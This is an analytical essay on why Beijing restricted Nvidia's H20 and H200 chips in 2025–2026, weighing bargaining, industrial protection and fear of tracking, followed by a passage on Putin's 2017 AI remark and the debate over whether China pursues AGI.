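On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to discuss backdoors (hidden ways into a device that bypass its normal security) and other vulnerabilities in the H20 chip. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked the company for an explanation and supporting documents. In the notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the CAC based its suspicion on two claims, that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions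 and that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

Neither ground shows that the H20 contained anything hidden, and the regulator cited no test of the chip. Lawmakers had proposed location checks on AI chips under export controls, in a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. But a bill cannot change chips already made, and a company may master a technique without building it into a particular product.

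A location check also requires much less access to the chip than a backdoor provides. In one possible design, a server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The exchange doesn't let the server read the user's data or switch the chip off, although a government that could require location checks might later require those capabilities too.

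Nvidia answered in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The denial is weak evidence about the H20, because a company with something to hide would have written much the same. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* points out that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, and also used it to urge American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips. Nvidia and the Chinese regulator therefore both wanted future chips to be built without such features.

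The private guidance that followed is more informative than the summons because officials addressed it to people who would have to change their orders, though they could expect some of it to leak. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over several weeks. The notices were strictest about government and national security work, by both state enterprises and private companies.

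### Six hundred thousand chips in Hong Kong

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. The same day, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026), American prosecutors made public a case against a network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Beijing then limited purchases of the H200, which Chinese companies could now import legally. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) calls the months that followed an unusual stand-off, in which Washington was willing to allow the sales but Beijing held them back.

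Beijing relaxed its position slightly in July 2026. Companies that wanted H200s had to tell officials how many they needed, what they would use them for, and why a Chinese chip would not do. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, a small number for an industry in which a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

On 5 November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports (republished by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). The stockpile figure comes from two people. One person also said that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. On the unofficial market in mainland China, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. If that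 price is accurate, the restrictions were costing Chinese AI companies a lot of money.

The stockpile figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. A year earlier, such a server cost about 2 million yuan, or 250,000 yuan a chip. At that price, the stockpile would be worth about 150 billion yuan (more than $20 billion). Yet Nvidia shipped only $2.4 billion worth of its Hopper series, which includes the H200, to China in its fiscal third quarter, according to the Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). That would buy roughly 65,000 chips, about as many as a handful of companies would have if each had bought 10,000. Both figures could be right if Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the chips, or if Nvidia booked the sales in another quarter or country. Otherwise, the sources may have exaggerated.

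### The case for bargaining

The best evidence that Beijing was using the chips as leverage is the timing. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) points out that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm. American officials had just agreed to allow sales of the H20 to China, and China responded by calling the chip dangerous. Less than five months later, Washington offered a much better chip, the H200. If Chinese negotiators had hoped that disdain for the H20 would improve the offer, they got what they wanted. The H200 decision also followed trade negotiations between the two governments, though Nvidia had its own reasons to lobby for it.

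China used mineral exports as a bargaining tool. In December 2024 it responded to American chip controls by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in products from semiconductors to ammunition. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025, after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea. The suspension was due to end on 27 November 2026.

Eleven days before China's suspension of its minerals ban was due to expire, Washington announced new rules. Data centres outside China would in some cases need a licence to rent computing power to Chinese companies, and chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries would face new checks. China's Commerce Ministry protested that the rules broke the two presidents' understandings, and threatened unspecified countermeasures. Letting the suspension expire would have carried out that threat,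 but the ministry extended the suspension on 24 November. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the new end date as 27 January 2027.

An analyst relying only on the warning would have expected retaliation that week. But the extension lasts only two months, so the threat remains useful. Xi and Trump are due to meet at a G20 summit in Florida in December, and other parts of the truce expire on 10 January. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient and had "many options" (*China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, 2026).

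The limits on H200s look quite different from the minerals ban. The ban has a published text, its suspension has an end date, and Washington knows what Beijing wants in return for extending the suspension. A threat works only if the other side knows how to make it stop. The reports about H200s describe Chinese officials questioning Chinese companies about their orders, which puts little pressure on the White House. The limits also continued for at least eleven months after Washington made the concession. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but if it mainly wanted better hardware, it still had good reason to take the H200s while it waited.

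### Huawei, the AI companies and the ministries

Chinese companies disagree about Nvidia for commercial reasons. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* summarises a commentary on this conflict by Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Huawei makes AI chips and would like the government to keep American ones out, while Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek build AI models and urgently need Nvidia's chips. Smith thinks this is why Beijing has blocked imports, allowed them and blocked them again since mid-2025.

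Huawei cannot yet replace Nvidia. Smith cites an industry estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei in 2026, and Huawei admitted in September that it could not meet Chinese demand. The gap matters most for training (building a model), because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. Inference (running a finished model for users) is easier to move to Chinese hardware. The *Global Times* mentions a June test in which Huawei and a unit of China Mobile ran an inference system on a working telecoms network.

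The July 2026 permission follows that division closely. Officials let companies buy H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. Analysts Feng quotes saw the permission as a way to ease the shortage temporarily while domestic chipmakers catch up. Neither a negotiating tactic nor a fear of hidden trackers explains the split between training and inference as well, because a tracker would be just as worrying in a chip used for training.

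The agencies involved have different duties, and their public behaviour matches them:

| Agency | What its duties give it reason to want | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | No foreign access to Chinese data | Summoned Nvidia in 2025 |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Strong domestic chipmakers, but also enough chips for AI firms | Gave Reuters no comment on H200s |
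| National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency | Data centres that work and do not depend on foreign suppliers | Gave Reuters no comment on H200s |
| Commerce Ministry | Good terms in the trade truce | Threatened the US, then extended the minerals pause |
| Ministry of State Security | Foreign technology, and protection from foreign spies | Reportedly helped firms obtain chips |

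The tests for infighting here are the same as for *Pravda* and *Izvestia* in 1954: whether the differences last, whether they follow each institution's interests, and whether anyone is punished for them. The Chinese agencies' behaviour does follow their interests, but five loyal departments carrying out one agreed policy would behave the same way. None of the agencies publicly contradicted another. A fourth member of the Politburo came under investigation on 24 November, but The Straits Times does not connect the case with chips.

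The New York Times has reported that the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body under Ding Xuexiang, coordinates the drive to overcome American restrictions. If the commission also decides how many H200s to let in, Beijing's switching between blocking and allowing them could be one committee changing its mind as the shortage eases or worsens. There is strong evidence of a conflict of interests, but little evidence that ministries fought each other over it.

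### Why a buyer can distrust a chip and still want it

Beijing's fear of dependence has become easier to defend since the CAC made its allegation. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced its new rules, and the next day Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping H200s and expected no data centre computing revenue from China in the current quarter. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research institute, complained in the *Global Times* that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Even if the CAC was wrong about backdoors in the H20, Beijing was right to worry about relying on the chip, because a supplier that can stop deliveries overnight has power over its customers.

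Officials who had this fear would first want to keep the chips out of sensitive places, as the August 2025 guidance did, but they might accept a limited number elsewhere. The same degree of distrust can justify both decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip costs 60 and will do work worth 100 unless the seller disables it first, which has a probability of 0.2. An AI company should buy it, because the average gain is 0.8 × 100 − 60 = 20. In a military command network, a shutdown at the wrong moment might do a further 1,000 of damage, which would make the average result 20 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −180.

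The same reasoning supports limits on quantity, since a company can rearrange its work if it loses a tenth of its chips but not if it loses all of them. Users can also reduce some of the risk by cutting a data centre off from the internet, which would stop a chip from reporting its location. But that would not help if the designers made the chip shut down when it missed a regular check.

Chinese institutions with military ties have kept seeking Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* describes a New York Times review of 3,800 procurement records. In about 500 cases, military units, including some that simulate nuclear explosions, had tried to get Nvidia chips. The records run from 2019 to 2025, so many of the requests must predate the CAC's warning. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found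 that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

These purchases are evidence against the idea that Beijing thinks every Nvidia chip is compromised. They are weaker evidence against a milder fear, because fifty-six chips in research institutes are a very small exposure, and a laboratory running simulations can survive a shutdown that an air defence system could not.

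Beijing's position on rented chips is harder to explain. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that American chips provide about two-thirds of the AI computing power available to China, with 18 percent coming from legal purchases, 22 percent from smuggling and 23 percent from renting data centres abroad. The United States can cut off China's access to a rented chip in Malaysia more easily than to a chip in Guizhou, as the November rules showed. If Beijing's main worry was American control, it should have discouraged renting before imports. Instead it protested when Washington restricted renting. Beijing may have had no good way to replace rented capacity, but that would mean it put its need for computing power ahead of its fear of American control where it was most exposed.

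### The report on the Ministry of State Security

On 21 November 2026 the New York Times reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had made advanced chips a priority for at least two years. According to a news agency's summary in the Nagaland Post, *China's spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026), a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, helped Chinese companies buy and smuggle chips and collected intelligence on the chip industry. The Times attributed this to current and former security officials from Asia, Europe and the United States.

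The number and spread of the officials make it unlikely that the story was simply invented. But intelligence services in allied countries share reports, so several officials may have been repeating one original source, just as ten Chinese newspapers may repeat one instruction. The timing also suited anyone who wanted stricter controls, since the story appeared five days after the new American rules and during the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive.

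Independent evidence supports some of the account. In April 2026, Chen called in a Party journal for a more intense struggle against technological blockades. That confirms his ministry's interest in the subject but doesn't reveal what its officers do about it. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million, that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments show that smuggling routes exist, but not that a ministry organised them. Smith argues that sellers in Shenzhen advertise restricted servers too openly for the trade to be against the Party's wishes. Open advertising is good evidence that officials tolerate the trade, but Chinese officials also tolerate many trades that no spy agency runs.

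Beijing has called the wider espionage allegations "pure fabrication". It would presumably have said so whether or not they were true, so its denial is no better evidence than Nvidia's was. The ministry very likely does gather intelligence on chips, since most large intelligence services probably do. The claim that it helps smugglers is plausible, but it relies on officials whose evidence no outsider has seen.

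If the report is right, one part of the Chinese state was helping companies get chips that Washington forbids while another part was limiting chips that Washington allows. A government that wanted Nvidia's best hardware in a few places, and Chinese hardware everywhere else, might well do both. Smuggled chips are scarce and expensive, and they go to buyers who need them badly enough to take the risk. Several hundred thousand legal H200s could have taken much of the market that Huawei needs to fund its next chip.

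### Coverage of Jensen Huang's fall and return

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence believed Chinese state security had recruited Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. She had allegedly targeted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive and the best-known American advocate of selling advanced chips to China. Nobody has independently verified the allegation. He admitted an affair without naming the woman, resigned on 12 November and got his job back on the 23rd, after Trump assured the board that he posed no risk to national security.

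Chinese outlets took Jensen Huang's side from the start. In a 9 November commentary, the *Global Times* asked for "hard, independently verifiable evidence" (described in Percival, 2026, *Chinese state paper suggests Jensen Huang probe is politically motivated*). A day later, *US lawmakers' China chip push over Nvidia CEO's personal controversy* (Deng, 2026) quoted Chinese scholars who saw "McCarthyist logic" in the affair and tied it to new bills on chip exports. The Foreign Ministry's spokesperson said more briefly, and in almost the same words on successive days, that the spying allegation was unsubstantiated and meant to smear China.

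Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the resignation in one neutral sentence. News agencies always write urgent bulletins this way, so the neutrality would be a sign of deliberate distance from the tone of the *Global Times* only if Xinhua usually added comment to its urgent bulletins.

Foreign observers drew opposite conclusions about what Beijing wanted. Palmer Luckey, founder of the American defence company Anduril, claimed that China had welcomed Huang's resignation because it did not want its companies to use Nvidia's chips and Huang was their chief salesman. Steve Tsang of SOAS University of London, quoted in *Chinese state media celebrates Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (Cole, 2026), thought Beijing "could not have been happier" to see him reinstated.

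The *Global Times* drew the same lesson from Huang's exit and his return, so its coverage cannot settle which of them Beijing preferred. When he left, *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026) quoted experts who expected any new American restrictions to encourage Chinese innovation. When he came back, an opinion article concluded that China had no choice but to build its own chip supply chain faster. The coverage does show what the newspaper's editors wanted Chinese companies to think about buying American chips.

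In the second reaction, the paper published its call for vigilance less than three hours after Nvidia's announcement, according to The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026). The previous afternoon, the paper had still reported that Nvidia's board did not intend to take Huang back. So the editors probably had no advance word of his return and based the commentary on a position they were already taking. A *People's Daily* article under one of the well-known pen names could hardly have gone through its usual rounds of drafting that quickly.

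The *Global Times* also chose its sources carefully. *Several Chinese tech firms report no disruption from Nvidia CEO's exit* (2026) quotes a maker of testing equipment and a maker of heat-control materials, neither of which trains AI models. By contrast, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned after the American rules of 16 November that they could delay the training of next-generation models. A week after its reassuring report, the *Global Times* itself quoted an expert who thought that companies' existing H20s and H200s would sustain their current operations for only six to twelve months, and that training new flagship models would be the bigger problem. This admission is more credible than the reassurance because it doesn't fit the newspaper's usual theme. It also confirms that Chinese companies were still using many H20s after the guidance of 2025.

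Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, expected Huang's return to change the timing and tone of Beijing's response but little else. "For Beijing, the decisive question is whether Washington changes the restrictions themselves," he told reporters.

### Weighing the explanations

The matrix below uses six pieces of evidence to compare the three explanations of what mainly sustained Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips from August 2025 to November 2026. The second explanation includes rivalry among companies and ministries, because the evidence so far is not enough to distinguish that from a deliberate policy of protection. Each number is an illustrative guess at how probable the evidence would be if that column's explanation were right. The last column divides the highest number in the row by the lowest, so a row with a 1 there does not help an analyst choose among the explanations.

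| Evidence | Bargaining | Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Fear of tracking or dependence | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CAC publicly summons Nvidia two weeks after the H20 ban ends | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Guidance against the H20 is strictest for government and security work | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Limits outlast the H200 concession, leaving a stockpile in Hong Kong | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
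| Buyers get small quotas and must explain why Chinese chips will not do | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| The *Global Times* defends Jensen Huang and preaches self-reliance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Officials describe state help for smugglers | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 |

The guess for protection in the second row is 0.5 because governments that favour domestic suppliers often start with their own purchases, which are the easiest to control. The guesses in the last row are close together because foreign officials might describe state smuggling even if it had not happened. The stockpile and the continuing limits share a row because one decision produced both, and counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

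Multiplying the numbers in each column gives 0.0020 for bargaining, 0.0343 for protection and 0.0212 for fear. If an analyst starts by considering the three equally likely, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of about 4 percent for bargaining, 60 percent for protection and 37 percent for fear.

The low figure for bargaining is fairly robust. Someone who thinks Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips might raise the 0.2 in the third row to 0.5, but bargaining would then reach only about 8 percent. The order of fear and protection depends on a single guess. If the probability that a fearful government would impose quotas and demand explanations is 0.5 instead of 0.3, fear rises to 49 percent and protection falls to 48. The two most quotable items, the summons and the *Global Times* commentaries, contribute almost nothing to these estimates. The record therefore gives good reason to doubt that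 the chip limits were mainly a negotiating tactic, but it doesn't help much in choosing between fear and protection.

Beijing may want to protect Chinese chipmakers, or it may fear hidden functions in Nvidia hardware. These motives are hard to tell apart because either would lead it to favor fewer Nvidia chips and more Chinese ones, but they would lead to different exemptions. A protective government would let anyone, including a state laboratory, import a chip that Huawei cannot match, and would cut the quota as Huawei's output grew. A fearful one would refuse state users even when they had no good alternative, and would care less about what private companies use for inference. If American law begins to require location checks, a fearful government would shut out the new chips and keep accepting older ones, while a protective one would treat them alike. Chinese buyers have ordered more than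 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that American rules permit. If Beijing admits them in those numbers, fear will look like a much less important motive.

The case for bargaining could still recover. If Trump and Xi renew their truce before 10 January 2027 and Beijing promptly releases the chips in Hong Kong, the 0.2 in the third row will prove too low. The test has become less conclusive since November, because Nvidia has stopped its own shipments and Beijing may no longer be alone in keeping those chips out of China.

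## Putin's 2017 remark and the debate over China's pursuit of general AI

How badly a government wants chips depends partly on what it expects AI to become. Western writers have often tried to infer that expectation from a few sentences by national leaders, and the one they have quoted most is Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

### The lesson in Yaroslavl

Putin made the remark on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, during a televised lesson in Yaroslavl, northeast of Moscow. The pupils were about to choose a career. According to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he opened by warning them that some countries had larger populations and better technology than Russia. He listed promising fields, including space, energy, transport, biology and cognitive science, but did not mention AI until later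 in the lesson.

Putin called AI the future of all humankind and spoke of great opportunities and unpredictable threats. He told the pupils that whichever country took the lead in AI would become "the ruler of the world", as Meyer (2017) reports in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. He added that it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in AP's translation (*Putin*, 2017). GantNews reports that he wanted to keep AI out of any single "pair of hands". He promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share its know-how with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology.

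The full passage is mostly about the danger of someone else's monopoly. The promise to share is little evidence of Russia's intentions, because a country that is behind gives up nothing by offering to share a lead it doesn't have. Russia also shares nuclear technology largely by selling reactors. But both the promise and the warning are consistent with a leader who expects others to take the lead.

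### A sentence becomes a strategy

Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war* noted that month that the reassuring second half of the passage had been "lost in the din". Elon Musk responded to the first half by tweeting that national competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. Four days after the lesson, CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), a commentary from a Washington think tank, treated the line as an unusually frank statement of what security officials in many countries already believed.

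The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, went further. Its *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* cites the line immediately after China's 2017 AI plan, as a public announcement of "Russia's intent to pursue AI technologies". This gives an answer to schoolchildren the same standing as a government plan, though the press accounts of the lesson mention no such announcement. By 2022 the habit was common enough to draw criticism. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* argues that analysts often quoted these words to explain Russian military AI as part of a global race, when competition was only one of several motives.

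Some observers even thought Putin was hinting at secret breakthroughs. Bendett (2018), in *In AI, Russia Is Hustling To Catch Up*, compared this idea with Russia's AI spending, which was probably about 700 million rubles ($12.5 million) a year, a tiny sum by American or Chinese standards. Bendett read the remark as an admission that Russia was behind and had to gather its resources, which fits the opening remarks that few people quoted. Nocetti (2020) called the line hyperbole. Unlike Khrushchev with his missiles, Putin had not claimed to possess anything, so there was no false claim to expose. But analysts could have noticed that the presidents of a leading AI power and a lagging one would be about equally likely to call AI decisive, so the line was almost useless for telling which kind of country Russia was.

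Russia set out a real programme two years later, in 2019. On 30 May Putin called for much more research money, and a deputy prime minister said a federal project might cost about $1.3 billion over six years, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019). That would be roughly $217 million a year, some 17 times Bendett's figure, though the two sums may not cover the same things. TASS also quoted Putin as saying that anyone with a monopoly in AI "will rule the world", which combined his famous 2017 line with the warning about monopoly that was usually left out. In October he signed the decree *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (Kremlin, 2019), which approved a strategy to 2030 and required annual progress reports and money in each year's draft budget. An analyst looking for Russia's announced intent should cite this decree.

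Putin was still warning about monopoly in late 2023, when he called foreign domination of AI "unacceptable and dangerous", according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's AI monopoly*. At the time, a count published by Stanford University listed 16 significant AI systems from the United States, eight from Britain, three from China and one from Russia.

Russia's position in November 2026 was still weak. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reported that Putin promised at the country's main AI conference to spread AI through the whole economy. He also proposed extending the national strategy to 2036 and named electricity, power grids and complex components as bottlenecks, according to the state broadcaster's site Vesti. Russia makes no advanced chips, and sanctions have cut off American ones, so its supercomputers run on old Nvidia hardware,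 Reuters reported. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) covered Ukrainian drone strikes that hit Sber and Yandex data centres in October.

Moscow has looked abroad for help and for customers. AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) describes the Kazakh president inviting Sberbank and Yandex to Kazakhstan, a month after he met Nvidia's chief executive. A Kazakh financial group has ordered a large number of Nvidia's B300 chips, and a new Russian decree lets companies use foreign data centres with the security services' approval. On Putin's promise to share AI, Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) reports that a new Russian law puts domestic models under state control and that Moscow wants to export the same arrangement.

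The line on its own conveyed that Putin thought AI was important, but it was a poor guide to what he would do about it. A reader who also read the next two sentences would have expected complaints about Western monopoly and a search for partners, which is what followed.

### One set of Chinese texts, two conclusions

The dispute over China is harder because both sides quote authoritative documents at length. Some analysts think the Chinese state is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Others think Beijing mainly wants useful AI in factories, hospitals and offices.

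*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the fullest case for the first view. *China's AI Strategy*, a September 2025 essay by Di Dongsheng, is a good statement of the second from inside the Chinese establishment. Di is a professor at Renmin University who often meets economic and foreign-policy officials. He compares the American search for superintelligence to a Daoist quest for immortality, and Chinese AI to a skilled old craftsman who improves one trade at a time.

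Most of the texts in dispute allow either reading:

| Text | What it contains | Read as a drive for AGI | Read as industrial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council's AI plan, July 2017 | "Data-driven" general AI models and theory among the research topics | The state named general AI as a target early | It is one topic in a very broad plan |
| Xi Jinping to the Politburo, October 2018 | A call for scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones" | Disruptive breakthroughs of this kind imply AGI | Xi also wanted to upgrade industry, and did not use the term |
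| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | A call to seize the advantage in AI, from basic theory to chips | China wants to lead in everything, including AGI | Companies are to lead, and traditional industries are to benefit |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | Plans for "general" and "industry-specific" large models | Frontier models are now part of industrial strategy | A "general" model is simply one not built for a single industry |
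| State Council's "AI+" programme, August 2025 | Goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, with AI agents across the economy | Agents and large models are steps to AGI | The goals concern use |

Johnson's best argument is that a state can spread AI through its factories and pursue AGI at the same time, since factory AI funds the pursuit of AGI and makes it politically acceptable. He is right that the "AI+" programme is not evidence against an AGI project, because a government with such a project would also want AI in its factories.

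However, by the same reasoning, he can't count the programme as evidence for his view, because a government with no interest in AGI would also have published it. None of the passages he quotes from it contains the Chinese term for AGI, and he describes the capabilities in it as "AGI-adjacent". If frontier research and ordinary industrial use both count as signs of an AGI strategy, it's hard to imagine a Chinese AI policy that wouldn't count, a problem shared by people who believed the Sino-Soviet split was staged.

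### Translating 通用人工智能

Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of one term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the usual Chinese translation of AGI. 通用 is also the ordinary word for "general-purpose", so the term can refer to a machine with human-level abilities in all areas or to a chatbot that can do many jobs. A Chinese official drafting a plan can leave the meaning open, but English has separate expressions for the two, so a translator has to choose one.

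The surrounding words often show what "general" means. When the industry ministry discussed general large models, it paired them with industry-specific ones, so "general" there means general-purpose. Johnson nevertheless takes the meeting as a sign that AGI had been "written into the operating system of national industrial strategy". That inference is too broad, because it would also attribute an AGI programme to any company that sells a chatbot.

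Similarly, contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui in December 2023 had titles about innovative applications of 通用人工智能. More than 300 teams entered the one in Anhui. The entrants can't have been applying human-level AI, because it didn't exist.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is a much better example for Johnson's side. The city founded it in 2020 with support from two national ministries, and the state funds it to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a human being, which is AGI in the strong sense. Beijing's municipal measures of May 2023 appear to use 通用人工智能 in both senses. They called for new paths to it through robotics and brain-inspired systems, a description that doesn't fit the chatbots that already existed well. They also called for applying it to medicine, finance and driving, where existing models would be enough.

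Johnson's account of the term's history has a flaw that matters for his argument. The phrase he quotes from the 2017 plan includes 通用人工智能 as a research topic, yet he writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" it by name, and that it became an explicit goal only later. The later change was in how often officials used the term, and ChatGPT's release in the meantime gave officials everywhere a reason to talk more about general-purpose models.

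### What a missing term can show

Xi did not use the term in his 2018 remarks, and in 2025 he still used the older set phrase "new generation AI". Sceptics could take this as evidence that he doesn't care about AGI. Johnson answers that the 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions".

A leader's failure to mention AGI is informative only if he would probably have mentioned it had he wanted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader who wants AGI would name it in 50 percent of his major speeches on AI, and one who doesn't would name it in 5 percent. Each speech without the term then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53. If the speeches are independent, two without the term would lower the probability that he wants AGI from 50 percent to about 22 percent. But if a leader who wants AGI would name it in only 10 percent of his speeches, the same two speeches would lower the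 probability only to about 47 percent.

The second case is probably closer. Chinese leaders repeat set phrases, and "new generation AI" was already one. A leader who wanted AGI might also avoid announcing it while the United States was deciding which chips to let China buy. The wartime analysts could learn from ten days without a German threat of reprisal because the threats had been constant. Xi has no comparable habit of mentioning AGI, so analysts can learn less from his silence about it.

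The leadership has not been completely silent either. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, according to the published summary of its meeting. The summary is more authoritative than any provincial plan, and Johnson doesn't mention it. But the meeting was about the economy and took place five months after ChatGPT's release, so the members may well have meant general-purpose models.

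The top leadership's limited use of the term suggests that AGI is not yet a slogan officials must repeat, which affects how to read provincial documents. Fu describes local governments rushing into AI to avoid missing out, including Guangxi, whose Party secretary said it "cannot be absent" from the field. An economist who advises the industry ministry warned that such support could create overcapacity. A provincial plan with 通用人工智能 in its title may show which words attract subsidies that year.

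Researchers may be working on general AI even if leaders don't mention it in speeches. BIGAI was three years old before the Politburo's summary used the term. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi* warned that AI could escape human control, but officials who fear this aren't necessarily trying to build powerful AI.

### Doubts about large models

Writers who think Beijing is practical rather than ambitious also cite Chinese officials and scientists who find AI overhyped, but these skeptics often doubt different things. Sun Weimin, the internet regulator's chief engineer, said that large models were still far from being real production tools. Taken literally, his remark questions the "AI+" programme, which depends on such tools, more than it questions AGI. Xi's question about whether every province should develop AI was about duplication.

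Song-Chun Zhu, a sceptic about large language models, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". He thinks the fuss over large models has crowded out basic research. Zhu also heads BIGAI, a state institute for building AGI. He sees no contradiction, because he thinks AGI will come by another route. An analyst who took his remark as a sign of official doubts about AGI would therefore misread his aims.

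Di's essay needs care because he explains Chinese pragmatism partly with a stereotype, that disbelief in gods lies deep in Chinese bones. He is also urging a policy, that China should win over developing countries with cheap, open AI models, even at a loss. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, introduces the translation and agrees that the leadership "so far seems to favour" practical uses. But she attributes to Xi a "no less messianic" belief that AI can solve the country's problems, which is compatible with being practical about methods.

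### Budgets, chips and open models

Spending would be a better guide to China's aims than vocabulary if the accounts were detailed enough. Fu notes that AI-related spending is still under 1 percent of China's output, while electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels contribute 8 percent. This suggests that AI has not taken over the economy, but 1 percent of China's output is nearly $200 billion a year, which could cover a serious AGI project. China also has much less computing power than the United States, which affects what it can build. But the same chips can train a model for hospitals or one meant as a step to AGI, so total computing power is weak evidence of China's aims.

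Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is more telling. It limited purchases of the company's H200 chips while hundreds of thousands of them waited in Hong Kong. Leaders who expected AGI within a few years, and thought it would decide the contest with America, would have had a powerful reason to acquire every chip they could. The limits are strong evidence against a crash programme but weaker evidence against a longer one, because a patient government might accept a slower start to avoid depending on American chips. When officials did relax the limits, they favoured training new models over running old ones, as a government that cared about frontier AI would.

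The state has also let companies release their best models openly. Di says that Chinese firms in general-purpose AI all publish models that anyone can download. He sees this as a way to frustrate American monopoly, and the reasoning resembles Putin's view that the country in second place gains from sharing. Allowing this would be reckless if officials thought a company was close to a decisive strategic technology. An order to stop publishing the strongest models would therefore be a much better sign of an AGI race than another speech about seizing the advantage. So would a single national project that pooled the computing power now divided among rival companies. The order would still be ambiguous, because Beijing might issue it to stop foreigners from profiting from the models or finding security flaws in them.

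### What DeepSeek wants and what Beijing wants

Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and some say so. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. From this and DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025, Johnson concludes that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Wu has a commercial reason to promote AGI, because his company sells computing power and customers who believe in AGI will need a lot of it.

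The evidence about DeepSeek is better. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that a leaked transcript of a closed meeting in May 2026 showed DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to AGI. Liang wasn't performing for the public, but his listeners were investors, who also like ambition, so the company's conduct should count for more than the transcript.

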